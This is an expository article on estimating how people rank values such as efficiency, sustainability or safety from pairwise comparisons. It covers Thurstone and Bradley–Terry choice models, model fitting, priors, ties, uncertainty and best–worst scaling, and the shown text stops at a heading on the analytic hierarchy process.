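# Learning value priority orderings from pairwise comparisons of options and trajectories

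## What it means to rank values, and what people can be asked to compare

A value here is a named standard by which people judge options, such as safety, comfort or cost. A value priority ordering ranks these standards from most to least important to one person. The task is to learn this ordering from pairwise comparisons, in which the person says which of two items they prefer, or which they place higher on a single value. The psychologist Louis Thurstone used comparisons to measure sensations in the 1920s, and *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) lists later uses in climate studies, research on ethical judgement and the training of AI systems.

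Value orderings are useful in both policy and software design. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* that a municipality drafting subsidies for solar panels should learn which trade-off lies behind residents' choices, such as sustainability against economic efficiency, rather than only count how many residents like each scheme. Their reason is that people's value preferences tend to be stable and will bear on the next decision too. Designers of software that acts for a user need the same information. A navigation program can pick the route its user would have picked only if it has some estimate of what the user cares about.

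### Two routes and two values

A small example from *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) is enough to define the remaining terms. A driver can take either of two routes. Route e1 runs through the city centre and is short, but congestion makes the car burn a lot of fuel. Route e2 follows the highway, takes slightly longer and uses much less fuel. Two values matter, efficiency and sustainability, and each route has a promotion score for each value that measures how far the route promotes it. The efficiency score is minus the travel time and the sustainability score is minus the fuel used, so a score nearer zero is better.

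| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights (2, 1) | Total with weights (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1, city centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 | −7.4 |
| e2, highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 | −7.5 |

The full set of promotion scores is the grounding, which defines what "efficiency" and "sustainability" mean for routes. Value weights measure how much each value's score counts in a person's overall judgement. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability for a driver, the weights are (2, 1), and the total for e1 is 2 × (−1.8) + 1 × (−2.0) = −5.6. The total for e2 is −5.4, so e2 ranks higher overall, although e1 scores better on efficiency, the value with more weight. Switching from e1 to e2 loses 0.3 on efficiency, which the weight doubles to 0.6, but gains 0.8 on sustainability.

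The driver's value system is the overall preference ordering over options that follows from the grounding and the weights. Here it places e2 above e1. Only the proportions of the weights affect the ordering, so (2, 1) and (2/3, 1/3) order every pair of routes the same way. In a 2024 paper, Liscio and colleagues instead use "value system" to mean the ranking of the values themselves.

The example shows how a ranking of values, a set of weights and a ranking of options differ. A second driver, with weights (3, 1), ranks efficiency above sustainability, as the first driver does, but chooses e1, so people with the same value priority ordering can choose differently. The preferred option changes from e2 to e1 when the weight on efficiency is 8/3 (about 2.67) times the weight on sustainability. A third driver, who ranks sustainability first, chooses e2 like the first driver, so people with opposite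 orderings can also make the same choice. Weights contain more information than the ordering does, but saying that one value counts "twice as much" as another is meaningful only relative to the units of the scores.

Some methods apply the values hierarchically instead of weighting them, so the most important value decides and the next one only breaks ties. Under these methods, anyone who puts efficiency first must choose e1, however much fuel it burns. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the weighted sum because it lets a large gain on a lesser value make up for a small loss on a greater one. But a weighted sum assumes that people have one fixed rate of exchange between any two values. It cannot represent people who refuse all trade-offs between them, or who agree with the philosopher David Wiggins, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, that "there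 is no general way in which A and B trade off".

### What a person can compare

The most direct approach is to ask people which of two values matters more to them, such as efficiency or sustainability. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, used a similar question. They showed people five or six life values at a time, drawn from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten, which includes benevolence, hedonism and power, and asked which was most important and which was least. Such answers provide evidence about the priority ordering without any promotion scores, but they presuppose that the person has a general priority, apart from any particular decision. Psychologists disagree about whether people do. Liang and colleagues describe one school that holds that people have stable preferences, which questions reveal,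 and another that holds that people construct preferences as they answer, influenced by the wording and the alternatives shown.

The presupposition is even weaker because priorities can change with context. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who generally values freedom over safety but reverses the two during a pandemic. Wording is a further difficulty. Liang and colleagues used "hedonism" and "pleasure, enjoying life, self-indulgent" as labels for the same value, but a respondent may not take them to mean the same thing.

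Asking the driver to choose between e1 and e2 ties the answer to something the driver might really do. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, use comparisons of options and test their method on real data about train route choices. But values can be inferred from an answer about options only with a grounding, and only if the values on the list motivated the person. A household that installs solar panels may have acted for sustainability, for economic efficiency, for both or for neither.

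The grounding can limit which rankings are possible, as shown by a Dutch consultation on energy policy that Liscio and colleagues analyse in a 2024 paper. Participants divided 100 points among six policy options. The simplest estimate treated each value as either relevant or not relevant to an option, and gave it the points of every option to which it was relevant. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so it received the full 100 points from every participant, and nobody could rank another value above it. The paper goes on to correct the table of relevance for each participant, using the reasons that people wrote down. With pairwise comparisons, a value on which all the options score the same would instead drop out of every comparison, so the answers would contain no information about its weight.

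An analyst can also treat a drive as a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. In the route example, each road segment is a state and the choice of the next segment is an action. Comparing two trajectories may feel no different to the driver from comparing two options, but the analyst now assumes that the promotion score of the whole drive is the sum of the scores of its steps. This is exactly right for time and fuel but doubtful for safety or comfort, since one frightening junction can spoil an otherwise calm hour. The assumption lets the analyst use scores for single road segments to score routes that nobody has compared. This is why trajectories are commonly used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by maximising a sum of rewards.

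People can also be asked which of two items better promotes a given value, such as whether the city route or the highway is more sustainable. A driver who doesn't care about sustainability can answer this, and so can an expert on fuel consumption, because the answer depends on the grounding, not on priorities. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) ask both kinds of question about the same pair of trajectories. Each respondent says which trajectory they prefer overall and then which better promotes each value, with answers coded as 1 or 0 to indicate the winner and 0.5 for a tie. The driver with weights (2, 1) would choose e2 overall, e1 on efficiency and e2 on sustainability.

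To use such verdicts for a whole group, the analyst has to assume that its members roughly agree on what each value means. But fairness, for example, can mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of workload. Two colleagues who define it differently can disagree about every proposed rota even if they give fairness the same weight, and an analyst who assumes they mean the same thing will mistake their disagreement for a difference in priorities. The paper with the two routes acknowledges that this assumption can fail in heterogeneous societies, including multicultural ones.

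### Comparisons, ratings and observed behaviour

Researchers could have people rate each value on a scale instead of comparing values, but respondents tend to rate most values between "somewhat important" and "very important". *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* reports this tendency and uses forced choices because of it. Decisions depend on the relative importance of values. For example, an employee whose boss makes an unreasonable request can comply, for the sake of conformity and security, or refuse, for the sake of self-direction. *Using Personal Values to Understand the Motivational Basis of Amity Goal Orientation*, which gives this example, still relies on ratings and derives relative importance by adjusting for each person's average rating. This adjustment corrects for a general tendency to give high ratings, but it cannot separate two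 values that a person rated equally.

The evidence is mixed on whether forced choices measure values better than ratings do. In a survey experiment about liberal democracy, *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) found that paired comparisons took longer than rating scales but gave more reliable results with higher construct validity, meaning that they better captured what they were supposed to measure. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had participants both rank and rate 42 values, and concluded that the ratings were more valid. This result counts against long rankings more than against paired comparisons, because a full ranking of 42 values settles 861 pairs at once and forces people to distinguish between values they may hardly be able to tell apart.

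The evidence is clearer for options. Fageot and colleagues report that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings, and they know of one paper that disagrees. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the aesthetic quality of the same images using both methods. Comparisons did better on all four measures, including agreement between experts, and the gap tended to be wider on subjective dimensions such as artistic conception. Ratings, however, are quick and supply a fixed reference point. A person who prefers e2 to e1 may think both routes dreadful, which the comparison alone would not show. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) therefore proposes using ratings for a first rough sorting and comparisons for ordering the close contenders. Values on a short list that a person holds dear are already close contenders, which is a fair reason to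 begin with comparisons there.

The other alternative is to observe what people do without asking them anything. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that this leaves a gap that more observation does not close. If a person repeatedly faces actions a, b and c and always takes a, any scores that put a on top fit the record, so the record doesn't show whether b is better than c. A single question about b and c would settle it. Behaviour also mixes preferences with mistakes. A driver who takes a slow route through the city centre may value short routes or may have misjudged the traffic. A question that states the time and fuel for both routes removes that doubt.

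Stated answers are weak in one respect, because the person has nothing at stake in giving them. Liscio and colleagues object in their 2023 paper that direct questions about value preferences often produce incomplete and hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. The objection applies most strongly to questions about named values and less to a choice between two concrete routes. It also helps explain why the paper with the two routes combines the methods. The program learns the grounding from comparisons on single values, then learns the weights from the routes a person actually takes. The team expects records of behaviour to be easier to collect than experts' judgements.

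### The place of the task in value inference

The same 2023 paper by Liscio and colleagues divides what it calls value inference into three steps. Identification finds the values relevant to a decision. Estimation works out how each person prioritises them. Aggregation combines the individual results into a priority ordering for a society, or into several where people fall into distinct groups. Comparisons of named values, options and trajectories belong to estimation, so any errors in the list of values from identification carry over to them. If the driver's list leaves out safety, and the highway is the safer road, a cautious driver's choice of e2 will look like a preference for sustainability.

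Liscio and colleagues illustrate such faults with Amber, an imaginary citizen in a consultation on COVID-19 rules whose estimated priorities differ noticeably from those of society at large. The list of values may omit something she cares about, or the estimate may be based on a misreading of her actions. She may also disagree that her priorities differ from other people's. They propose asking her about concrete choices, such as why she supported a particular proposal.

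Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out in their paper on societies and trajectories that the scheme has no step for learning what the values mean. Asking people which item better promotes a single value provides that step. In the two-route paper, this step comes before estimation, because weights on efficiency and sustainability can't be applied until the routes have scores. Estimation also needs a choice model, a formula for the probability that a person picks one item over another given the items' scores. This is because a driver who finds −5.6 and −5.4 nearly equal may well answer differently tomorrow.

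## How a choice model turns comparisons into scores

People do not always answer the same question in the same way. If someone puts safety above comfort 19 times out of 20, but comfort above cost only 11 times out of 20, then safety and comfort are probably further apart for that person than comfort and cost. A choice model uses such frequencies to give each item a score, with the same arithmetic whether the items are values, options or trajectories.

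### Scores with random error

Suppose that each item i has a fixed score s_i, and that on each occasion a random error ε_i raises or lowers the person's impression of it. The person chooses i over j whenever s_i + ε_i is greater than s_j + ε_j. This happens when ε_j − ε_i is less than s_i − s_j, so

P(i over j) = F(s_i − s_j),

where F(x) is the probability that the difference between the two errors is below x. The formula for F depends on what distribution the errors follow.

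Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), used normal errors. His examples were judgements such as which of two handwriting samples is better, and he soon applied the method to the seriousness of offences. In its general form his law is

s_i − s_j = x_ij √(σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j).

Here x_ij is the observed proportion of choices for i, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. The spreads of the two errors are σ_i and σ_j, and r is the correlation between the errors. A judge in a generous mood may overrate both samples, which makes r positive, or a fine sample may make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. Because the general form has so many unknowns, Thurstone also offered simpler cases. The simplest, Case V, assumes that the errors are uncorrelated and have equal spreads. The gap between two scores is then 1.41 × x_ij, measured in units of the common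 spread. If A beats B 80% of the time, x is 0.84 and the gap is 1.19. Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling", but statisticians now usually call it the Thurstone or Thurstone–Mosteller model.

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the same idea with errors from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, relate the two kinds of error to how an impression might form. If it is the average of many small stimuli, its error is approximately normal. If only the strongest stimulus counts, its error typically approaches a Gumbel distribution. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors has a logistic distribution, which gives

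P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))).

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The log-odds of choosing i over j are s_i − s_j. Many authors use the strength π_i = exp(s_i) instead of the score, and the formula becomes π_i / (π_i + π_j). The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this model in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

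In the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add along a chain of items, so odds multiply. If the odds of A over B are 4 to 1 and the odds of B over C are 7 to 3, then the odds of A over C must be 28 to 3, a probability of 0.90. Thurstone's Case V predicts 0.91 from the same figures. Detecting a difference that small would take thousands of answers, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. A good fit also doesn't reveal how the errors are distributed, because other error distributions lead to the same Bradley–Terry formula for pairs, as John Yellott showed in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (1977).

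### Fitting the scores to the answers

Suppose three values, A, B and C, are compared in pairs, ten times per pair. A beats B in 8 of the 10 comparisons, B beats C in 7, and A beats C in 9. The task is to find the three scores that make these 30 results most probable.

The probability of the answers, given some set of scores, is the likelihood. If the answers are independent, it is the product of the probabilities of the single answers:

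L = p_AB⁸ (1 − p_AB)² × p_BC⁷ (1 − p_BC)³ × p_AC⁹ (1 − p_AC),

where p_AB is the Bradley–Terry probability of A over B, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of answers gives the cross-entropy loss, which is smallest where the likelihood is greatest. With equal scores every probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The best scores bring it down to 0.479.

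These best scores have a simple property. For each item, the expected number of wins equals the observed number. A won 17 comparisons, B won 9 and C won 4, so the fitted probabilities must give A 17 expected wins, B 9 and C 4. Zermelo's method for finding the scores starts with a strength of 1 for every item and repeatedly replaces each strength with

(wins of i) / (sum over opponents j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j)),

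where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. The first update for A is 17 / (10/2 + 10/2) = 1.7. After one pass through the three items, the scores are 1.30, 0.80 and 0, taking C as the zero point. Further passes bring them to 2.22, 0.84 and 0. The physicist Mark Newman rearranged the equation in 2023, and his version reaches 2.02, 0.94 and 0 after a single pass. In tests on one simulated and three real data sets, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, found that Newman's method needed the fewest passes each time. For a short list of values, any of the standard methods takes a fraction of a second.

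Setting C's score to zero is a convention. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score does not change them. An analyst could instead make the scores sum to zero. A score of 0 for C therefore does not mean that C is unimportant. The comparisons would look the same whether the person cared deeply about all three values or hardly at all.

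A's strength is exp(2.22), or about 9.2, and C's is 1, so the odds of putting A above C are about 9 to 1. This does not mean that A counts nine times as much as C in the person's decisions, which is a claim about value weights.

### What it means for the answers to fit

The fitted scores give probabilities of 0.80 for A over B, 0.70 for B over C and 0.90 for A over C, which match the observed proportions to two decimal places. The model could have failed to match all three, because it has only two free numbers, the gap between A and B and the gap between B and C. The first two pairs fix those gaps, so the third pair tests the model. With ten values there are 45 pairs and only nine free gaps, which leaves 36 pairs to test it.

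Suppose A had beaten C in only 6 comparisons out of 10, with the other results unchanged. The order A, B, C still looks right, since each value beats the ones below it more often than not. But no set of scores reproduces all three proportions. The person's answers gave 0.8 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, while the best fit gives 0.67, 0.57 and 0.73. The Bradley–Terry model requires what Fang and colleagues call strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. Thurstone's Case V has the same requirement, so switching to normal errors would not help.

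Thirty answers are too few to detect even this misfit reliably. A standard goodness-of-fit test gives a p-value of about 0.13, so a person who followed the Bradley–Terry model would produce a discrepancy at least this large roughly one time in eight. A small study that finds no significant misfit is therefore only weak evidence for the model.

Scores can still be fitted when the model is wrong, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what they then mean in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted model approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true choice probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the fitted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average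 when the true choices followed the model and by 6.6 points when they did not. More comparisons reduce the random error but not the error due to the wrong model.

Because the fit weights each pair by how often it is compared, asking about one pair more often can change the fitted gap between another pair. In the example where A wins 6 of 10 comparisons with C, the gap between B and C is 0.28. If the analyst asks about A and C a hundred times instead of ten, and A again wins 60%, the gap between B and C falls to 0.04. The two values now look nearly tied, even though B still wins 7 of its 10 comparisons with C. The choice of questions affects only the precision of the scores when the model fits, but it also affects what the scores converge to when the model does not fit.

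If every pair appears equally often, Bradley–Terry scores rank the items by total wins, as a Borda count does. The model is more useful than counting wins when some pairs appear more often than others or not at all, or when the analyst wants probabilities and margins of error as well as an order.

### Missing links and unbeaten items

Suppose someone compares safety with comfort, and cost with sustainability, but never compares values across the two pairs. The answers then contain no information about whether safety ranks above cost. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call the probability of preferring one to the other arbitrary in such cases, because every probability from 0 to 1 fits the answers equally well. Comparisons must link all the items, directly or through a chain. If only a few comparisons join two groups, an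 error in those few shifts the score difference between every item in one group and every item in the other.

Scores can be infinite even when comparisons link all the items. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games. If p is the probability that the player wins a game, the likelihood is p⁵, which is greatest at p = 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a probability of 1 requires an infinite gap in scores. In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford found that scores are finite exactly when, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other group.

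People's answers about values can easily break this condition. Someone who always puts safety first gives it an infinite score. Someone who leans only moderately towards safety can also give it an infinite score if they answered just three questions about it and happened to choose safety each time.

The usual fix is a prior, an assumption made before seeing the answers that very large gaps are unlikely. One of Glickman's methods adds imaginary results to the data, with δ extra wins for each side of every pair. The analyst chooses q, the probability that the winner of a single comparison would win a second one between the same pair, and sets δ = (1 − q)/(2q − 1). If q is 0.75, δ is 0.5, and five wins out of five become 5.5 out of 6, which gives an estimated probability of 0.92 and a gap of 2.4. If q is 0.99, δ is about 0.01, and the same five wins give a probability of 0.998 and a gap of 6.2.

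Another method adds a phantom item with a fixed score of zero and gives every real item a fractional win and a fractional loss against it. A third, ridge regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared scores from the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to assuming a normal prior centred on zero. Glickman applied all three methods to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season, tuned each on held-out games, and got very similar scores. The strength of the prior matters more than the choice of method, as the gaps of 2.4 and 6.2 show. When a value never loses, the answers support ranking it first, but the analyst's prior determines how far ahead it appears to be.

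A prior can also hide a lack of comparisons between groups of values. If nobody has compared safety or comfort with cost or sustainability, ridge regularisation still gives all four finite scores by centring each pair's scores on zero. The software then prints a full ranking, although the order between the two pairs comes from the prior alone. An analyst should check before fitting that comparisons connect all the values, since the output will not show that any are missing.

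### Choosing from more than two items

The Bradley–Terry model also follows from an assumption about choice that does not mention errors. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that the odds between two items should not depend on what else is on the list. Under his choice axiom, if a person is twice as likely to pick safety as comfort from a list of ten values, they are also twice as likely to pick safety when the list contains only those two. It follows that each item has a strength, and that

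P(i from list S) = π_i / (sum of the strengths of all items in S).

For two items, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. In the three-value example, the strengths are about 9.2, 2.3 and 1, so a person who had to name the most important value would pick A with probability 0.73, B with 0.19 and C with 0.08.

The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to complete rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the top item from the full list, then the next from those that remain. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is the probability of picking A from all three (0.73) times the probability of picking B over C (0.70), which is 0.51. A person with these scores would therefore produce a different ranking almost half the time, even though A, B, C is the most probable one, so a single ranking is weak evidence about a value priority ordering.

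Analysts sometimes split a ranking into pairs and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them. A ranking of four values yields six pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because a ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. Counting them as six separate answers can make the scores look more precise than they are.

Luce's axiom fails when two items are near-duplicates. Suppose a person is equally likely to choose safety or comfort, and a researcher adds "ease", which to this person means almost the same as comfort. The axiom keeps safety and comfort at even odds, so each of the three items gets about a third of the choices. Safety would probably keep its half, with comfort and ease sharing the rest. The random-error version of the model assumes independent errors, but the errors for comfort and ease rise and fall together. Fang and colleagues note that critics usually illustrate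 the problem with a red bus and a blue bus, and that the axiom remains in use largely because it keeps the mathematics manageable. The problem matters when people choose from five or six values at once, as in the study by Liang and colleagues, but it does not arise in this form when they choose between only two.

### Choice consistency

Two people can have the same priorities and differ in how reliably they act on them. To represent this, modellers multiply the score difference by a number β, the choice consistency:

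P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s_i − s_j))).

When β is zero, the person is equally likely to choose either item. As β grows, the probability that they choose the item with the higher score approaches 1. If the person in the example became tired and their β fell by half, their probabilities would drop from 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.67, 0.60 and 0.75, but the order of the three values would not change.

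Comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scores, because doubling β and halving every score gives the same probabilities. Most analysts set β to 1, so the fitted scores include β as a factor. Thurstone had already set the scale in a similar way by using the spread of the errors as his unit, which he later described in *The Measurement of Value* as "frankly subjective". So if one respondent has a gap of 2 between safety and cost and another has a gap of 1, the first may care relatively more about safety or may have answered more carefully. Ratios of gaps within one person's scores are safer to interpret, because β cancels out. In the example, the gap between A and B is 1.6 times the gap between B and C, however consistently the person answers.

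Even this ratio depends on the errors having the same spread for every item. Another Thurstone paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, describes three specimens, A, B and C, whose errors widen from one to the next. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although one of the two gaps is 1.5 times as large as the other. Case V and the Bradley–Terry model would both treat the gaps as equal. The same thing could happen with values if people judge cost more consistently than fairness.

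The meaning of consistency also depends on who gave the answers. Thurstone's basic case is a single observer who judges each pair many times. That is practical with weights, which people can lift hundreds of times, but someone who has just said that safety matters more than comfort will remember that answer when asked again. In practice, the ten answers about A and B often come from ten people. Thurstone allowed for this if the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices". But a low β can then result from disagreement among people who are each perfectly consistent.

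### Ties and graded answers

Thurstone did not let his judges answer "equal", and the basic Bradley–Terry formula does not allow ties either. The simplest remedy is to count a tie as half a win for each option. Butler and Whelan point out that this breaks the assumption that each comparison has only two outcomes, but that it can work well if the analyst wants the scores and not the probabilities.

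Two older models treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability. P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed theirs in 1967. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, their starting point was that some judges cannot perceive small differences. A person reports a tie whenever their two impressions differ by less than a threshold, and this leads to

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + θπ_j),

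where θ is at least 1 and the threshold is the logarithm of θ. The probability of a tie is whatever remains after subtracting the probabilities of the two wins. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead adds a term for ties to the denominator:

P(i over j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j)),
P(tie) = ν√(π_iπ_j) / (π_i + π_j + ν√(π_iπ_j)).

The parameter ν sets how common ties are. In both models, ties are most likely between items with equal scores. The table shows how the models differ as the scores move apart. It uses θ = 2 and ν = 1, so that items with equal scores tie a third of the time in each.

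| Model | Score gap | i wins | Tie | j wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rao–Kupper | 2.2 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Davidson | 2.2 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |

In Davidson's model, the odds of a win for i against a win for j are still 9 to 1, as in the Bradley–Terry model without ties. In the Rao–Kupper model, they rise to about 16 to 1. *Tied Pools and Drawn Games* (2025) recounts that Davidson objected to the Rao–Kupper model because, under Luce's axiom, the odds should equal the ratio of the strengths. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's approach to choices among more than two items.

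A more elaborate model of ties can fit worse than a simple rule. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) tested Davidson's model against three rules of thumb: give both sides a full win, give each side half a win, or ignore ties. Davidson's model did clearly worse on both measures of fit. The data were contests between machine-learning algorithms, where a tie meant a negligible difference in performance, so the result may not carry over to people comparing values. Still, the result is a reason to try the half-win rule first when only the order of the values matters.

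The half-win rule is a special case of a method for graded answers. Let y be a number from 0 to 1 that records how far the answer favours i, with 0.5 for a tie, as in the coding that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use. The loss for that answer is

−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability of i over j. This loss is smallest when p equals y. If a person moves a slider to 0.8, the fit will try to give i an 80% chance of winning. That makes sense if the person meant "I would choose i about eight times out of ten". It makes less sense if they meant "i is clearly but not hugely better", since a person can be completely certain of a small difference.

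With an ordinal model, the respondent picks a category such as "much more important" or "slightly more important", and the model estimates from the data how large a difference in impressions each category requires. This avoids treating the slider as a probability. Agresti (1992) developed models of this kind from the Bradley–Terry formula. They need more data because each boundary between categories is another number to estimate.

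### How certain the ranking is

The scores of 2.22, 0.84 and 0 are estimated from only 30 answers. Their standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak, and a sharper peak means a more precise estimate. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, so a close contest gives more information about the size of a gap than a one-sided one. Because the zero point is arbitrary, the standard errors of the gaps are more useful than those of the individual scores.

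| Gap | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.38 | 0.67 | 0.07 to 2.69 |
| B over C | 0.84 | 0.61 | −0.36 to 2.04 |
| A over C | 2.22 | 0.75 | 0.75 to 3.68 |

The interval for B over C includes zero, so the answers don't settle which value ranks higher, even though B won 7 times out of 10. About twice as many answers in the same proportions would put the whole interval above zero. The evidence that A ranks first looks barely sufficient, because it depends on the intervals for A over B and A over C both being right. If we widen all three intervals so that they jointly hold with 95% confidence, the one for A over B includes zero too. The intervals are also approximate, particularly for A over C, where A lost only once.

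Fang and colleagues treat uncertainty about ranks as a harder problem than uncertainty about scores, because an item's rank depends on all the gaps between its score and the others, and a small change in one score can alter several ranks. They single out the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap as effective. It simulates how the scores vary together and uses the results to give a range of ranks for each item. The newer repro samples method does not assume that the estimates are approximately normal. If the analyst has used a prior, Glickman advises against taking the standard errors at face value, because they ignore the uncertainty in choosing the prior's strength. He suggests either resampling the data and repeating the whole procedure, including that choice, or doing a full Bayesian analysis.

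Most recent theory concerns large problems, such as ranking thousands of tennis players who have mostly never met. Statisticians have proved that, when pairs are chosen at random, the largest error in any score shrinks towards zero even if the fraction of pairs compared is only of the order of (log n)/n, where n is the number of items. With far fewer comparisons, the items would not all be linked. According to Fang and colleagues, there is still no general theory for uneven patterns of comparison. A study of ten values has only 45 pairs and can cover all of them, so its precision depends mainly on the number of independent answers for each pair. Ten answers from one person in one sitting may be worth far fewer than ten independent answers, and the formulas for standard errors do not correct for that.

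## Comparing named values with one another

When people compare named items directly, they choose one item over another in every answer. Thurstone used this design to study what he called social values, with crime as his subject.

### Thurstone's nineteen offences

Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), asked 266 students at the University of Chicago to judge 19 offences, including vagrancy, libel, forgery, arson and homicide. The students compared every possible pair, 171 in all, and underlined the offence they thought more serious in each. The order in which people condemn offences is indirect evidence of how they rank what the offences damage, such as life, property and reputation.

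Thurstone converted the proportions into standard deviations of a normal curve and averaged each offence's results against the others. He placed vagrancy, the least serious offence, at zero. Rape ranked first and homicide second, and all four sex offences ranked above every property offence. However, when the students compared the top two directly, 56% called homicide worse. Rape ranked higher overall because it scored higher against the other 17 offences, though Thurstone allowed that unreliable data might explain the reversal.

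Thurstone then checked whether the scale could reproduce the answers. Seduction scored 2.27 and forgery 1.56, in units of the spread of the difference between two impressions. If every offence had the same spread, that gap of 0.71 would predict that 76% of students called seduction worse. He estimated a separate spread for each offence, which raised the prediction to 83%. The actual figure was 82%. Some other predictions missed by 8 or 9 percentage points. Because he used the same answers to build and check the scale, it may fit new students' answers less well.

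Each student judged each pair only once, so the scale describes the group and not any one student. Thurstone called his reliance on pooled answers "a weak point in the argument".

Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same pairs and definitions to 260 college students in the late 1990s. Homicide now came first, as it did in a set of results from 1966 that Stone also lists, and vagrancy was still last. The one clear outlier was bootlegging, which Thurstone's students, who lived under Prohibition, had rated as more serious than Stone's students did. They had also rated seduction as more serious. Stone calls the two scales remarkably similar, but the correlation between them was only 0.51, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. The students also came from different colleges, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of seventy years from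 that of a different sample.

### Best–worst scaling

Few people will answer 171 questions carefully. Best–worst scaling, which the choice researcher Jordan Louviere invented in 1987, gets more information from each question. The person sees a short list and marks the most important and least important items. If they mark A as most important and D as least important in a list of A, B, C and D, the answer settles five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. With k items on the list, one answer settles 2k − 3 pairs, which is 7 out of 10 for five items and 9 out of 15 for six.

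Schwartz's ten basic values suit this format. They are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A researcher can arrange them in 15 lists of four so that each value appears six times and each pair appears together twice. Without this balance, a value listed mostly with less important values would look more important than it is.

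The simplest way to score a value is to count how often the person marked it as most important, subtract how often they marked it as least important, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. If someone marks security as most important in four of its six appearances and never as least important, it scores 4/6, or 0.67. If hedonism also appears six times and they mark it as most important once and as least important three times, it scores −0.33. Every list produces one "most" and one "least", so a person's ten scores always add up to zero and, like Bradley–Terry scores, measure only relative importance.

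A choice model can replace the counts, but the analyst must then assume something about how people arrive at the two marks. One model, known as maxdiff, assumes that they consider every possible pair and choose the one with the greatest difference:

P(i most, j least) = exp(s_i − s_j) / (sum of exp(s_k − s_l) over all ordered pairs on the list).

Another model assumes that people pick the most important item first and then the least important of those left. Using the same earlier scores of 2.22, 0.84 and 0 for A, B and C, the probability that a person marks A as most important and C as least is 0.57 under maxdiff and 0.51 under the two-step model. The two-step model is more realistic. When Louviere and his co-authors asked people at courses and conferences how they answered such questions, almost nobody reported comparing all the pairs.

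Liang and colleagues, who used the method on Schwartz's values, found it more reliable, meaning more repeatable, than asking for a ranking.

### The analytic hierarchy process

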